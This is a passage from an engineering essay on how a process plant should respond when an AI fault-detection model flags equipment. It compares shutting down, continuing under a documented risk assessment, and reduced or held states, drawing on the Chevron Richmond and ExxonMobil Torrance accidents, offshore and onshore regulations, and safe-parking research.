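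The evidence for production pressure is more mixed. In 2010 the refinery kept another unit running for two days with a leak of hot jet fuel, despite operators' concerns, until the leak became much worse. In 2011 Chevron calculated that the line that later burst would become thinner than its alert thickness of 0.14 inches (3.6 mm) before the next planned stop. It lowered the alert thickness to 0.1 inches, based on a calculation for one small part of the line, and postponed the replacement to 2016. CSB concluded that the refinery had come to treat running with hazardous leaks as normal. However, its account of the discussion at the pipe describes a mistaken diagnosis and a sense of urgency, but no argument about money.

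Chevron staff told regulators that they had installed about 2,000 clamps and leak seals in ten years, according to Trombettas's Cal/OSHA slides, *Updates to the Petroleum Safety Orders (PSO) and Process Safety Management Regulations*. CSB examined the refinery's use of clamps but could not determine whether it relied on them too heavily.

That number, about 200 repairs a year at one refinery, is a problem for any rule that requires stopping at every leak. Many of the repairs were probably on equipment that the crew could isolate, but if even a quarter had required a unit to shut down, the refinery would have had nearly one extra shutdown and restart a week. Accident investigators seldom see the leaks that held. A workable rule has to separate those beforehand from the leaks that will burst.

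### Deciding before the leak

On the day of the fire, Chevron had written instructions for fires, oil spills and releases of hydrogen sulphide, but none for a leak of process fluid. Some workers thought the unit should stop, but they left the decision to the managers present. CSB argues that people facing a leak should only have to check whether it meets criteria the company set in advance, rather than weigh the risk on the spot.

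It recommended that the American Petroleum Institute, which writes many of the refining industry's standards, require every site to have its own leak protocol, with these steps:

1. Put an incident commander in charge.
2. Hold a meeting of inspectors, metallurgists, operators and engineers to establish the pressure, the temperature, the amount of fluid, the possible causes and the worst case.
3. Set the exclusion zone according to the worst case.
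4. Keep out everyone who isn't essential.
5. Isolate the leak or, if that is impossible and the fluid is an immediate danger, shut down the unit. A fluid that is toxic or close to its ignition temperature qualifies.

This is narrower than Moure-Eraso's statement, since a drip of cool, harmless liquid would not require a shutdown. The Richmond leak would have required one, because the crew could not isolate it and the oil was hot enough to ignite. The protocol Chevron wrote after the fire would also require a shutdown for a similar leak. Under that protocol, the specialists meet at a safe distance and work through a checklist that includes the temperature and the corrosion history.

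A protocol also saves time. CSB considered two hours long enough for an emergency shutdown of the crude unit, or at least for getting the liquid out of the leaking line. The line ruptured at 6:30, so the crew needed to begin by about 4:30, 40 minutes after the operator found the puddle. Nobody there could have known they had only 40 minutes for review, and at 4:15 people were still being called to the scene.

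California has gone further and made shutdown the legal benchmark for refineries. Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' 2017 rule, *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, an employer must do one of three things before it lets employees near a leak: isolate the leaking equipment, shut down and depressurise the process, or define conditions for handling the leak that protect people at least as well as shutting down or isolating would. A refinery that wants to keep running must therefore show that this is as safe as stopping. The department opened amendments to the rule for comment in November 2025, but an early draft from the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, under the same title, left the clause on leaks unchanged.

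### Criteria for stopping at once

Most AI flags arrive before anything has leaked, so a rule about leaks covers only some of them. The premises of the stop-first view suggest four conditions for equipment whose failure could cause a serious accident. On a strict reading, any one of them is enough to begin a shutdown.

| Condition | Begin the shutdown if | At Richmond |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of containment | Hazardous material is escaping and the crew cannot isolate the source | Met when the operator found the leak |
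| Unknown damage mechanism | Nobody can say, from evidence about the failing part itself, what is damaging it and how it might fail | Met, although the group thought it knew |
| Loss of the last independent safeguard | The fault has disabled or is threatening the only remaining protection against the accident | Met, since only the thinning wall held back the oil |
| No time to verify | The check and the shutdown together could take longer than the equipment will last | Met from about 4:30 |

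The third condition depends on what counts as independent. Under California's rule, a safeguard is independent only if neither the original fault nor the failure of another safeguard can affect it. Two pumps on the same power supply therefore count as one safeguard against a power failure, though they may count as two against a worn bearing.

An unknown damage mechanism is the hardest condition to apply. A model can detect odd behavior in a machine without identifying the cause, so on a strict reading every unexplained flag on critical equipment would stop the plant. An owner could relax the condition by allowing a fixed time for a check that doesn't disturb the equipment or expose people to it, and starting the shutdown if the cause is still unknown at the deadline. The deadline has to leave enough time for the shutdown itself, a calculation the Richmond crew never made.

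### When stopping may be the greater danger

The main objection is that stopping can itself cause an accident, as the explosions and fires during past shutdowns and restarts suggest. The Richmond case is of little use in judging this risk because a crude unit is easier to stop safely. Its oil isn't generating heat by reaction, so it cools once the furnace is off. The peroxide in the Mitsui Chemicals reactor, by contrast, could still heat itself for hours after the emergency shutdown, so a rule that works for distillation could do harm in a reactor like that.

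Supporters of stopping first can reply that a plant that is dangerous to stop is already unsafe, because a power failure or a trip may force the same shutdown at any moment, even if the crew is not ready. The danger is a reason to design a safer stop and rehearse it. California's rule already requires some of this work. Refineries must write down the conditions for an emergency shutdown and assign tasks so that operators carry it out safely and in time. They must train operators in it, with refreshers at least every three years, and carry out a safety review before restarting after an unplanned shutdown.

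This is a good answer for the plant's owner, who has months to install a backup water supply or practise the sequence, but it is much less help to a crew that gets a flag tonight, before anyone has improved the shutdown. That crew has to compare the two dangers as they stand. California's wording leaves room for this, because another way of handling the fault can more easily match the protection of a shutdown when that protection is poor.

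Moure-Eraso also recommended moving people away, which the crew can do whether or not it shuts the plant down. Clearing the area carries almost none of the risk of a shutdown. At Richmond it would have kept most of the 19 employees out of the vapour, but it would not have protected the people living downwind.

### The worn cooling pump

In the hypothetical plant, nothing is leaking, but the flagged pump is the only source of cooling water because the standby pump is unavailable. If the flagged pump failed and the liquid in the reactor behaved like Mitsui's mixture at 96 °C, the crew would have about an hour and a half before a runaway reaction.

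The flag therefore concerns the last safeguard against a runaway, and a supporter of stopping first would begin an orderly shutdown this morning. The shutdown needs the pump, so if it takes eight hours, the bearing has to last those eight hours plus any time spent on further discussion. If the bearing seizes before then, the crew loses the cooling it needs to stop safely.

The technician can still check the bearing while the operators take the first steps, such as gradually reducing the feed. If the pump is sound, they can reverse those steps with little loss. If the check is inconclusive, they continue to a full stop. Everyone not needed for either job stays away from the reactor.

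If the reactor has a second supply of cooling water, such as an emergency connection to the fire main with its own power, and the crew has tested it recently, the pump is no longer the last safeguard and the crew can check the flag before shutting down. Without that backup, the crew shuts down first and accepts that it may have to restart the reactor after a false flag.

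## The case for continuing for a limited time under a documented assessment

Plants often run with known faults. A spare pump may be away for repair, or one of several gas detectors may have failed, and production continues until the equipment is repaired or replaced. Many engineers and regulators accept this if the crew makes up for the lost protection, records why the plant is still safe enough, and sets a deadline for the repair.

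Supporters of continuing for a limited time argue that a fault seldom removes every safeguard. If temporary measures can replace the lost safeguards for a few days, the crew can repair the fault without the dangers of a shutdown and a restart. Opponents worry that the plant will end up running on temporary measures for years.

An operational risk assessment is the document that supports such a decision. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore oil and gas regulator, sets out the procedure in detail in *Operational Risk Assessment* (2025). It adapted the guidance from a 2012 guideline by the British offshore industry's trade association, now called OEUK. OEUK's own *Operational Risk Assessment (ORA)* is mainly for offshore installations, though OEUK considers its principles useful in other industries with similar hazards. NOPSEMA's guidance covers failed or degraded equipment, not AI flags.

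### How an assessment works offshore

In Australia, a company that runs an offshore platform needs an accepted safety case, a document that identifies the possible major accidents and the controls that prevent or limit them. Each critical control has a performance standard. A fire-water pump, for example, might have to deliver a certain flow within a certain time. A control that no longer meets its standard is impaired, and an impairment is the usual trigger for an assessment. The crew may discover the impairment during routine work, a scheduled test or an incident. An assessment is also needed when equipment runs outside its design limits or when a loss of staff could affect safety.

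The platform manager decides on the immediate response. If a rule written in advance covers the fault, the manager applies it. Otherwise the manager has to ask what the impaired control is for, when it would have to work, what could replace it, and how well the replacement would perform when most needed. If the answers don't give enough confidence, NOPSEMA expects the manager to suspend or shut down the affected operations. Continuing in the meantime requires clear, documented reasons. The manager can always shut down without waiting for an assessment.

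A team then makes the full assessment, including engineers responsible for the equipment and some of the workers exposed to the danger. They identify the major accidents that the impaired control was supposed to prevent, and estimate their likelihood and consequences as if nothing had replaced the control. A low likelihood at this stage doesn't justify continuing without effective extra measures. The team also looks for effects on other controls. If gas detection fails, for example, alarms, ventilation trips and the emergency shutdown may not start when they should.

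Next, the team looks for compensating measures, which are temporary controls that replace part of the lost protection. NOPSEMA wants it to consider them in this order:

1. Shut down the affected equipment.
2. Replace or supplement the impaired control with other equipment.
3. Restrict work in the area, for instance by banning welding or the opening of pipes.
4. Have a person do the job, such as watching a reading that a machine normally monitors.

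If the team chooses a weaker measure over a stronger one, it records why. Measures that rely on people rank last because people fail more often than automatic systems, and because several assessments may each give the same operator another task.

NOPSEMA lists shutdown first because it treats stopping as a way to eliminate the hazard, but a reactor full of self-heating liquid stays dangerous for hours after the feed stops. A chemical plant that copied the list unchanged would be preferring shutdown without examining it. Its team needs to assess shutdown like any other option, including the hazards it creates and the equipment it depends on.

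The team also has to consider the other impairments on the platform. For example, if an earlier assessment relied on a fire-water pump to make up for a failed gas detector, that assessment no longer holds once the pump fails. NOPSEMA therefore asks companies to keep an overview, available both offshore and onshore, of all open assessments, impaired controls and temporary measures. It also recommends tracking the number of open assessments. A rising count suggests that equipment is deteriorating or repairs are falling behind, although it doesn't measure risk directly.

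Approval goes to more senior people as the risk increases. NOPSEMA stresses the role of technical authorities, who are named engineers outside the production chain of command and must agree to any departure from a safety standard. In its sample division of roles, the technical authorities review and endorse the assessment, but the platform manager or operations management approves it. The procedure must also cover nights and weekends, when these specialists may be unavailable.

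While the permission lasts, someone regularly checks that the measures are still in place, and each new shift has to learn about them. Every assessment has an expiry date, and the company must repair the fault by then. The assessment closes when the fault is gone. NOPSEMA generally discourages renewing an assessment to gain more time, which it calls "re-setting the clock". If the company doesn't intend to restore the control within a fairly short time, NOPSEMA regards this as a change to the platform itself, and the company must revise and resubmit its safety case.

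### Writing the rules before the fault

NOPSEMA advises companies to do much of this work before anything breaks. Some failures are easy to foresee, such as an emergency shutdown valve that won't close, a fire-water pump that won't start, or a lifeboat that is out of use. For each, a competent team can decide in advance whether the crew should stop, limit operations or continue, and what measures that would require. The crew can then follow a rule instead of devising one with little time, few specialists and pressure to keep producing.

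A company that waits for a failure before assessing the risk may have to shut down anyway until it has finished the assessment and put the measures in place. It doesn't have to include its rules for continued operation in its safety case, but doing so may avoid having to revise the case during a fault. Even with a rule, the crew still has to check for other impairments at the time.

The leak protocol that the CSB recommended after the Richmond fire is based on the same idea, but NOPSEMA's rules can also permit the plant to continue. A chemical plant that installs fault-detection software could write similar rules, because it knows which machines the model monitors. For each machine, the plant could record what depends on it, what could replace it and for how long, and how long an orderly shutdown takes. This wouldn't work for a flag about the whole process rather than particular equipment.

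A plant would also need to change NOPSEMA's trigger. A pump with suspected bearing wear may still deliver its full flow and so meet its performance standard. On a strict reading, it then isn't impaired and nobody has to assess anything. The plant could add its own trigger, such as any AI flag on safety-critical equipment that a field check hasn't ruled out within a fixed time.

### As low as reasonably practicable

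The team may recommend continuing only if it has made the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). NOPSEMA takes this to mean that the company can show, with reasons, that it could not reasonably adopt any other practicable option to reduce the risk further. British courts have long read the phrase to mean that a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

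Suppose hiring a diesel pump would reduce the chance of a runaway over the next few days from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and a runaway would cause £100 million of harm, including deaths and injuries. On average, the pump would prevent £90,000 of harm. If it costs £5,000 to hire, the company has to hire it. The company would probably have to hire it even at £100,000, because a cost slightly above the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

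A plant with few available measures could pass this test and still be too dangerous to run. NOPSEMA therefore also expects companies to set a limit on the acceptable remaining risk. It warns that reducing the risk from an impaired control doesn't necessarily make the risk acceptable.

The test becomes more complicated when stopping is dangerous. The company may count lost production as a cost of shutting down, but only in a comparison weighted toward safety. The harm that a shutdown might cause reduces the benefit of stopping. The team should record the two separately, because combining them as "the cost of a shutdown" can make a financial preference look like a safety argument.

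### Faults in the safety instrumented system

IEC 61511 is the relevant standard for the systems that trip a chemical plant. Clause 11.3 of the 2016 edition, which IEC (2017) republished with an amendment, covers how the system behaves when a fault is detected. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a long-standing contributor to the American committee on the subject, reads out and explains the clause in his company's podcast.

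When anyone finds a dangerous fault in the safety instrumented system, the plant must take compensating measures to maintain safe operation. If it can't, it must take a specified action to achieve or maintain a safe state. A self-test, a manual test or "any other means" may reveal the fault, and that wording is broad enough to cover an AI flag about a sticking trip valve. Marszal adds that a plant may always choose to shut down instead, and that many prefer to.

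Some compensating measures are automatic. If three sensors measure the same level and any two can trip the plant, the other two continue to protect it after one fails. Without a spare sensor, a person may have to take over. Plant staff then have to specify which other reading that person will watch, the value at which they will act, what they will do and whom they will call. The person watching should act further from the danger point than the automatic system would, since people react more slowly.

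Marszal wants this person to have no other duties. They must also be able to act within the process safety time, the interval between the start of a dangerous upset and the accident it would cause. If they can't, he thinks the plant should shut down.

Under the clause's last sentence, an alarm counts as part of the safety instrumented system if a compensating measure depends on an operator taking a specific action in response to it. If a plant replaces a failed trip with an operator who closes a valve whenever a model raises a flag, the flag serves as an alarm, so the model presumably becomes part of the safety system too. Japan's Liaison Council bars learned models from functions rated SIL 2 or higher, so a plant that follows both documents could not use this substitute for such a function.

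Clauses 11.8.4 and 11.8.5 cover bypasses, in which technicians disable part of the safety system to test or repair it. The plant must define the maximum duration of a bypass and provide compensating measures throughout. For repairs, Kenexis takes this maximum from the repair time the designers assumed when they calculated the system's reliability, commonly 72 hours. Marszal says the figure is based on a device failing at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon and waiting for Monday's day shift, so the repair itself should take less than a shift.

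The time limit matters because the risk accumulates. In the earlier example, a failure gets past the control system, the operator and the trip about once in 1,100 years. With the trip bypassed, a failure gets past the other two about once in 110 years. The chance of this is about one in 13,000 over 72 hours and one in 110 over a year. A second person who watches the process full time could restore the factor of ten if they are as reliable as the trip. The operator who already answers the alarms can't, because the calculation already counts that operator.

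### The rules onshore

OSHA, the US federal workplace safety agency, first proposed a process safety rule requiring plants to correct any equipment deficiency before using the equipment again. According to Louisiana Law Blog, companies objected that this would force a shutdown every time. OSHA accepted in 1992 that many situations didn't require one. The final rule also lets a plant correct equipment that is outside its acceptable limits "in a safe and timely manner", as long as it takes the steps necessary to assure safe operation in the meantime.

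OSHA cited BP and BP-Husky for continuing to use undersized relief valves at a refinery. That citation failed because the companies had sealed neighbouring valves open, which gave the pressure another way out until they could install a permanent fix. The decision was still under review when a blog described it.

American plants must also follow a management of change procedure, which requires them to review an alteration before making it. The review must cover the technical reason for the alteration, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Kenexis recommends treating every bypass as a temporary change under this procedure. Standards Malaysia's *Functional Safety* (2011), which adopted the 2003 guidance to IEC 61511, added a paragraph requiring strict control of bypasses through management of change or a similar procedure.

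An early AI flag may not fall under either American requirement. For refineries, the California Department of Industrial Relations defines a change as an alteration in equipment, procedures, organisation and so on that could affect a process. A clamp or a bypass fits this definition, but a pump bearing that wears out in normal use probably doesn't, because nobody has altered anything. If the pump's readings are all normal, the pump isn't clearly outside its acceptable limits either.

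British sites that hold large amounts of dangerous material come under the COMAH regulations, which require major sites to write a safety report. HSE says the report should describe how the site identifies ageing equipment and determines its condition. In *COMAH safety reports*, SLR Consulting lists the removal of safety-critical plant among the changes relevant to revising the report, and urges companies to have well-developed change management procedures. These duties give a site reasons to assess a fault, but they don't include steps for a crew to follow when it has just discovered one. The offshore procedure could provide those steps, provided the site rethinks the role of shutdown in it.

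### A risk-acceptance record for the cooling pump

NOPSEMA's steps and Marszal's questions about human substitutes suggest what a plant should write down when it keeps running despite an AI flag. In the hypothetical plant, suppose the technician's check of the cooling pump was inconclusive. Suppose also that the reactor has an emergency water connection to the fire main, driven by a separate diesel pump, and that the crew successfully tested it today. A completed record might look like this, with invented figures:

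| Entry | Cooling pump |
|---|---|
| Fault and evidence | Possible bearing wear. Vibration is 3.6 mm/s by handheld instrument, normally about 2.0. Bearing temperature and water flow are normal. Result of oil test due tomorrow. |
| Model version and score | Version 4.2. Score 7.1, threshold 5.0. It raised four flags on pumps last year, and inspections confirmed two. |
| Hazard | Loss of normal cooling, with about 90 minutes to a runaway at the present temperature. |
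| Other impairments | Standby pump away for three more days. No other open assessment relies on the fire main. |
| Options compared | Stop now: needs this pump for eight more hours, then a restart. Reduce the feed: needs less cooling, but still depends on this pump. Continue: needs this pump for up to 72 hours, with the fire main as backup. |
| Compensating measures | A dedicated operator can open the fire-main connection within ten minutes, and each shift tests it. A fixed vibration alarm works independently of the model. The low-flow trip stays in service. Nobody works on either water system or enters the area without need. |
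| Limits that end permission | Begin an orderly shutdown if vibration reaches 4.5 mm/s or rises by 0.5 in four hours, if the bearing exceeds 80 °C, if water flow falls below its safe minimum, or if the fire-main connection becomes unavailable. |
| Approval | Name and signature of the operations manager, with the written agreement of the technical authority for pumps. |
| Expiry | 72 hours after approval, or when the standby pump takes over, if sooner. |

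The plant can continue mainly because of the fire-main connection. An operator who needs ten minutes to open it has a comfortable margin if a runaway takes about 90 minutes. If the liquid were at 120 °C, where the Mitsui mixture would run away in less than six minutes, the operator could not open it in time. Without the connection, the assessment should almost certainly end in a decision to stop.

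The limits on vibration and temperature offer less protection than they appear to. OSHA requires plants to document safe upper and lower limits for temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions, but permission to keep running has to end well before the process reaches them, because the orderly shutdown takes eight hours and needs the pump. If a technician measured the vibration only every four hours, the bearing might have to last almost 12 hours after crossing the vibration limit. A continuous alarm would cut this to about eight hours, but no vibration reading can guarantee that a worn bearing will last that long.

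The expiry time also needs to allow for how long a shutdown takes. If a shutdown takes eight hours and the permission to keep running ends at noon on Thursday, the crew has to start shutting down by four that morning unless the standby pump is ready.

The record includes the model's version because a software update could lower the score while the bearing gets worse. For the same reason, the vibration alarm works independently of the model. If the crew relied on the model alone to watch the bearing for three days, the model would itself become a safeguard, and its failure could go unnoticed. The crew closes the assessment only after the standby pump has taken over and someone has inspected or replaced the bearing, even if the score falls sooner.

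The table compares the options only in words. Assigning probabilities to them would require estimating how likely the flag is to be right.

### Whether the paperwork lets faults linger

A team that knows its managers want to keep the plant running can often find measures that make the risk look acceptable. NOPSEMA warns companies not to use an assessment to justify their intent to continue, and it wants everyone taking part to understand that the outcome may still be a shutdown.

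Software can make the problem worse. Marszal recommends his company's bypass software partly because a plant enters the compensating measures for a device only once, and the form is already filled in the next time. This saves work, but measures that were adequate last year may depend on equipment that is out of service today.

Critics can also cite temporary repairs that were left in place for years. After the Richmond fire, Cal/OSHA found nine temporary clamps and fittings on leaking equipment that Chevron had failed to repair permanently for as long as seven years, Insurance Journal (2013) reported. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Cal/OSHA Issues $963,200 in Penalties for Refinery Fire* (2013), the agency accused Chevron of "pervasive" violations of leak repair procedures throughout the refinery. In the example of the bypassed trip, leaving the bypass in place for seven years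 would raise the risk from one in 13,000 to about one in 16.

To settle Chevron's appeal, Cal/OSHA agreed to withdraw nine of the 17 violations and amend five others, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Cal/OSHA and Chevron Reach Settlement of Citations Appeal* (2017). Chevron agreed to pay the original penalties and about $227,000 more. The announcement doesn't identify the withdrawn violations, so the settlement neither confirms nor refutes the charge about the clamps.

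Nine clamps are also few compared with the roughly 2,000 clamps and leak seals that Chevron staff said they had installed in ten years. If only these nine were left in place too long, the refinery replaced more than 99% in reasonable time. But inspectors don't count every clamp after an accident, so the share left too long could be much higher.

In a second case, workers at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, fitted a temporary clamp to a three-inch nozzle flange after a leak in 2011. In September 2015 the unit leaked highly toxic hydrofluoric acid, and Cal/OSHA linked the leak to the clamp, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Cal/OSHA Cites ExxonMobil for Unrepaired Leak at Torrance Refinery* (2016). ExxonMobil replaced the nozzle in January 2016.

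These cases show that temporary repairs can last for years, but not that a formal assessment caused the delay. The pipe that burst at Richmond is better evidence for the critics. Chevron had a limit, an analysis and a new date when it lowered the pipe's alert thickness and postponed the replacement to 2016, but the pipe burst in 2012.

A vague deadline also leaves much more room for dispute than a calendar date. Slides in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Updates PSO PSM Regulations* describe a dispute over a rule that temporary leak seals be replaced "during turnaround or other appropriate opportunities". The parties disagreed about whether this meant the next turnaround (a planned stop for maintenance) or could allow a later time. The case went through a hearing, a reconsideration and a superior court before they settled.

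Plants that are dangerous to stop are especially vulnerable to repeated extensions. Suppose a shutdown and restart carry a risk of one in 10,000, and each 72 hours of running with the fault carries a risk of one in 13,000. Each time the 72 hours run out, continuing looks slightly safer than stopping. But by the end of the first extension, the total risk from continuing is about one in 6,500, and the plant may still have to stop for the repair. The team should therefore compare the risk of stopping now with the risk of running until a realistic repair date. If that date slips, the team should ask why the first estimate was wrong and whether the new one is more reliable.

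It is hard to find figures on how often plants with temporary permission to keep running miss the deadline in their operational risk assessment. Two sources describe related problems but do not give this rate. In Britain, HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)* tells offshore inspectors to look for hazard studies with unfinished actions, and for actions that a company has marked complete but never carried out on site. For the chemical engineers' Hazards 35 conference, Holroyd listed maintenance backlogs among the changes during the pandemic that could affect risk.

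Defenders of the procedure reply that crews will run the plant with faults whether or not anyone assesses them. An informal agreement to keep an eye on a pump has no expiry date, so nobody can tell when it is overdue. With a register of assessments, a manager or an inspector can see which ones have expired and ask why. On this view, the old clamps show the need to enforce deadlines. Abolishing temporary permissions would mean many more shutdowns and restarts, and might encourage crews to hide minor faults.

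This reply makes a convincing case for a register, but a register doesn't enforce anything. The procedure works only if an expired permission has consequences that the production manager can't simply waive. One option is to make an orderly shutdown the default at expiry, so anyone who wants to continue must justify a new assessment from the beginning.

Companies could test both arguments with records they should already have. They would need each assessment's original expiry date, the number of extensions, the repair date, and the result of an unannounced check on the compensating measures. If an auditor picks 60 of a site's open assessments at random and finds every measure in place, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 of the site's open assessments have missing measures.

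The share of assessments that end in a shutdown would also help show whether the procedure is a formality. It probably is if a site has carried out several hundred assessments and none has led to a shutdown, unless rules written in advance already stop the plant in the clearest cases. Researchers could compare sites where permission to keep running lapses automatically with sites where a manager can renew it, to see whether strict deadlines shorten repairs or only lead to more shutdowns.

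## The case for a reduced or held state

Designers can give a plant held states between stopped and running, so that the crew can avoid both a full stop and full production on doubtful equipment. Many process-control engineers think the arguments for stopping first and for continuing under assessment frame the choice badly, because they mostly cover only the stopped and running conditions.

### Milder responses first

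*How safe are emergency shutdowns in real life?*, a paper by engineering contractors, points out that many emergency shutdowns only exchange one upset for another. It therefore recommends that a plant's automatic responses act in order of severity. After ordinary control, the mildest response is a protective controller, which does nothing in normal running. When a measurement nears its limit, the controller moves a valve of its own or takes over one that an ordinary controller was using. Operators can't switch it to manual, and they can change its target only slightly or not at all. A common example protects pumps, which are damaged if too little liquid passes through them. When the flow falls too low, the controller opens a line that returns some of the liquid to be pumped again, so the pump keeps running and the low-flow trip isn't triggered.

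If protective control isn't enough, an alarm calls the operator. After that comes the cutback, and the emergency shutdown is last.

The contractors designed their cutback system for a residue hydrocracker, which breaks down the heaviest part of crude oil under hydrogen. Cracking absorbs heat and the reaction with hydrogen releases it, so an upset that disturbs the balance can overheat the reactor and form coke. An emergency shutdown stops the unit without removing the coke, which may then prolong the stoppage. Eight conditions can start a cutback, listed here from the lowest priority to the highest:

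1. Loss of fresh gas
2. High temperature on the reactor wall, a sign of uneven flow inside
3. Loss of liquid flow
4. Partial loss of recycled gas
5. High reactor temperature
6. Total loss of recycled gas
7. Total loss of both fresh and recycled gas
8. Very high reactor temperature

Besides changing feed, gas and pressure, the system can cool the recycled gas. The trigger determines which actions it takes and how far each goes. In a mild upset it may lower the target temperature of a feed heater, and in a severe one it turns the heater down to its minimum. A higher-priority condition interrupts the response to a lower-priority one. If the reactor temperature passes a third limit, "extremely high", the emergency shutdown takes over.

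Each trigger has a short delay so that an operator already managing a disturbance can prevent an unnecessary cutback. The article doesn't give the length of the delay, but it has to fit within the margin between the limits. If the temperature is rising by two degrees a minute and the next limit is 20 degrees away, a two-minute delay uses a fifth of the margin.

The cutback has its own instruments, most of them duplicated so that one bad sensor doesn't trigger it. It runs on the plant's ordinary control system, so it can't replace the separate emergency shutdown. The contractors plausibly expect it to make emergency shutdowns less frequent, but they report no operating record. An owner could test this by counting how many cutbacks ended with a return to normal operation and how many ended in a shutdown anyway.

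### Safe-parking

A cutback moves the plant to settings that designers chose for known upsets. A broken valve or heater is harder to plan for, because the crew may need it to keep the plant steady. In a 2008 conference paper, *Safe-Parking of Nonlinear Process Systems*, Gandhi and Mhaskar proposed a method for choosing a temporary operating point, or park point, to use during the repair.

Let *x* be the state of the process, meaning its temperatures and concentrations, and let *u*₁ to *u*ₘ be the settings of its actuators, such as valves and heaters. Each setting has a minimum and a maximum. The state changes according to

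d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*₁(*x*)*u*₁ + … + *g*ₘ(*x*)*u*ₘ.

The functions *f* and *g* come from a model of the plant. Suppose the first actuator fails and goes to its fail-safe position, *u*₁ = *u*fail. For a cooling-water valve, this is usually fully open.

The method depends on the stability region of an operating point, the set of states from which the controller can bring the plant to that point without exceeding any actuator's limits. To estimate this region, engineers choose a function *V*(*x*) of the plant's state *x* that is zero at the operating point and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. They then find the largest number *c* such that the available actuator settings can make *V* decrease wherever *V*(*x*) ≤ *c*. The estimated region is Ω = {*x* : *V*(*x*) ≤ *c*}. Because *V* keeps decreasing, the plant stays inside this region on its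 way to the operating point.

A park point *p* has to meet three conditions:

1. The remaining actuators can hold it: *f*(*p*) + *g*₁(*p*)*u*fail + *g*₂(*p*)*u*₂ + … + *g*ₘ(*p*)*u*ₘ = 0 for some settings *u*₂ to *u*ₘ within their limits.
2. The plant can reach it from its state when the fault occurs: *x*(*t*fault) ∈ Ωₚ, the stability region of *p* with the failed actuator.
3. The plant can return to normal after the repair: *p* ∈ Ωₙ, the stability region of the normal operating point with every actuator working.

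Gandhi and Mhaskar's main theorem uses a stricter third condition, that all of Ωₚ lies inside Ωₙ, so the crew can return to normal control as soon as the repair is finished. Under the weaker condition, the controller may first have to keep steering the plant towards *p* until it enters Ωₙ. Engineers can check the first and third conditions for every actuator before anything breaks, but the second depends on the plant's state when the actuator fails.

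Their example is a simulated 100-litre stirred tank in which substance A turns into B and releases heat. Warming the cold feed takes about 33 kilowatts, of which the reaction supplies roughly 23 and a heater 10. When the heating valve fails shut, no permitted setting of the cooling and the feed can hold the reactor at its normal operating point. The last column below uses the reactor properties given in Gandhi's 2010 doctoral thesis, *A safe-parking framework to handle faults in nonlinear process systems*.

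| Operating point | Temperature | Unreacted A (kmol per cubic metre) | Return to normal after the repair | Temperature rise if all of A reacted without cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 393 K | 0.447 | – | About 90 degrees |
| S1 | 396 K | 1.05 | Fails | About 210 degrees |
| S2 | 393 K | 0.93 | Succeeds | About 185 degrees |

S1 and S2 differ by only three degrees and slightly in concentration, so an operator would have no obvious reason to prefer one. But S1 is outside Ωₙ, and in the simulation the reactor can't return to normal from S1 even though the heater works again after eight minutes.

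Both park points also contain more than twice the usual amount of unreacted A, because without the heater the reaction has to supply all the heat, and that takes a richer mixture. If the cooling then failed, the temperature could rise about twice as much in the parked reactor as in normal running. A park point can therefore be stable and still be more dangerous than normal running. When several points qualify, Gandhi and Mhaskar choose between them by the cost of getting there, staying there and returning. They allow owners to add other criteria, and an owner of a reactor like this one would need to add the stored heat.

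The 2008 paper assumes that the controller has access to every temperature and concentration, that the model is exact, and that someone has already diagnosed the fault. Later work relaxed these assumptions. In one of Gandhi's simulations, the controller had to estimate some of the measurements. It never reached a park point it chose before the estimates had settled, but it did reach a different one it chose afterward. *Integrated Fault Diagnosis and Robust Safe-Parking for Fault-Tolerant Control of Nonlinear Systems*, by Du, Nease and Mhaskar, extended the method to an actuator that sticks in an arbitrary position.

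Choosing a reduced or held state requires an estimate of how large the fault is, as Mhaskar points out, as well as knowing which device has failed. A flag for unusual vibration doesn't provide that estimate. But an early flag can arrive while every actuator still works, which gives the crew the best chance of reaching a held state.

Parking one unit also affects its neighbours. In Gandhi's example of two reactors in series, a park point that suited the first reactor on its own kept the second from staying at its normal operating point. When the first was parked at a different point, the second ran normally during an eight-hour repair. All these results come from simulations, none of which includes a valve that leaks when it should be closed.

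### The explosion in Safe Park at Torrance

ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, had a held state that the company called Safe Park. In February 2015, a fluid catalytic cracker there exploded after almost two days in that state, according to CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017).

The trouble began in the expander, a turbine that used exhaust gas from the regenerator to help drive the unit's air blower. On 11 February it started to vibrate more than usual, which tends to happen when catalyst dust builds up on the blades. Workers cleaned it the next day and tried again on 16 February without success. At 12:50 that afternoon the vibration reached its limit, and the control system put the unit into Safe Park. It stopped the feed, the blower and the expander, closed the slide valves between the reactor and the regenerator, and sent steam into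 the reactor. Hydrocarbons stayed in the distillation column. The electrostatic precipitator, a dust filter that makes sparks in normal use, stayed on to comply with air-quality rules.

Two barriers were supposed to keep the hydrocarbons away from the air. Catalyst would pile up on the closed valve below the reactor and plug it, and steam would keep the pressure in the reactor higher than in the column. The catalyst barrier failed within minutes because six years of flowing catalyst had worn a gap of about 16 square inches (100 square centimetres) in the valve. ExxonMobil's own assessment of the valve's wear had assumed four to five years between overhauls. The routine test closed the valve only partway, so it confirmed that the valve could move without checking whether it could seal.

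After four failed attempts to restart the expander, managers decided to open it for inspection while the unit stayed in Safe Park. The refinery had written an exemption from its normal isolation rules for the same job in 2012, and the managers reused it. One manager took it to five others individually for approval, and nobody checked whether conditions were still the same. The exemption allowed the steam flow to fall as low as 2,000 pounds an hour, which no one had calculated. When an operator asked whether the figure should be much higher, a supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it.

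On the morning of 18 February, steam was escaping from a flange that workers had opened beside the expander, which meant the catalyst plug was missing. A manager's notes from that morning include the question "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?", but work continued. A supervisor had the main steam flow reduced from about 20,000 to 7,500 pounds an hour by 7:16 so that workers could get to the flange.

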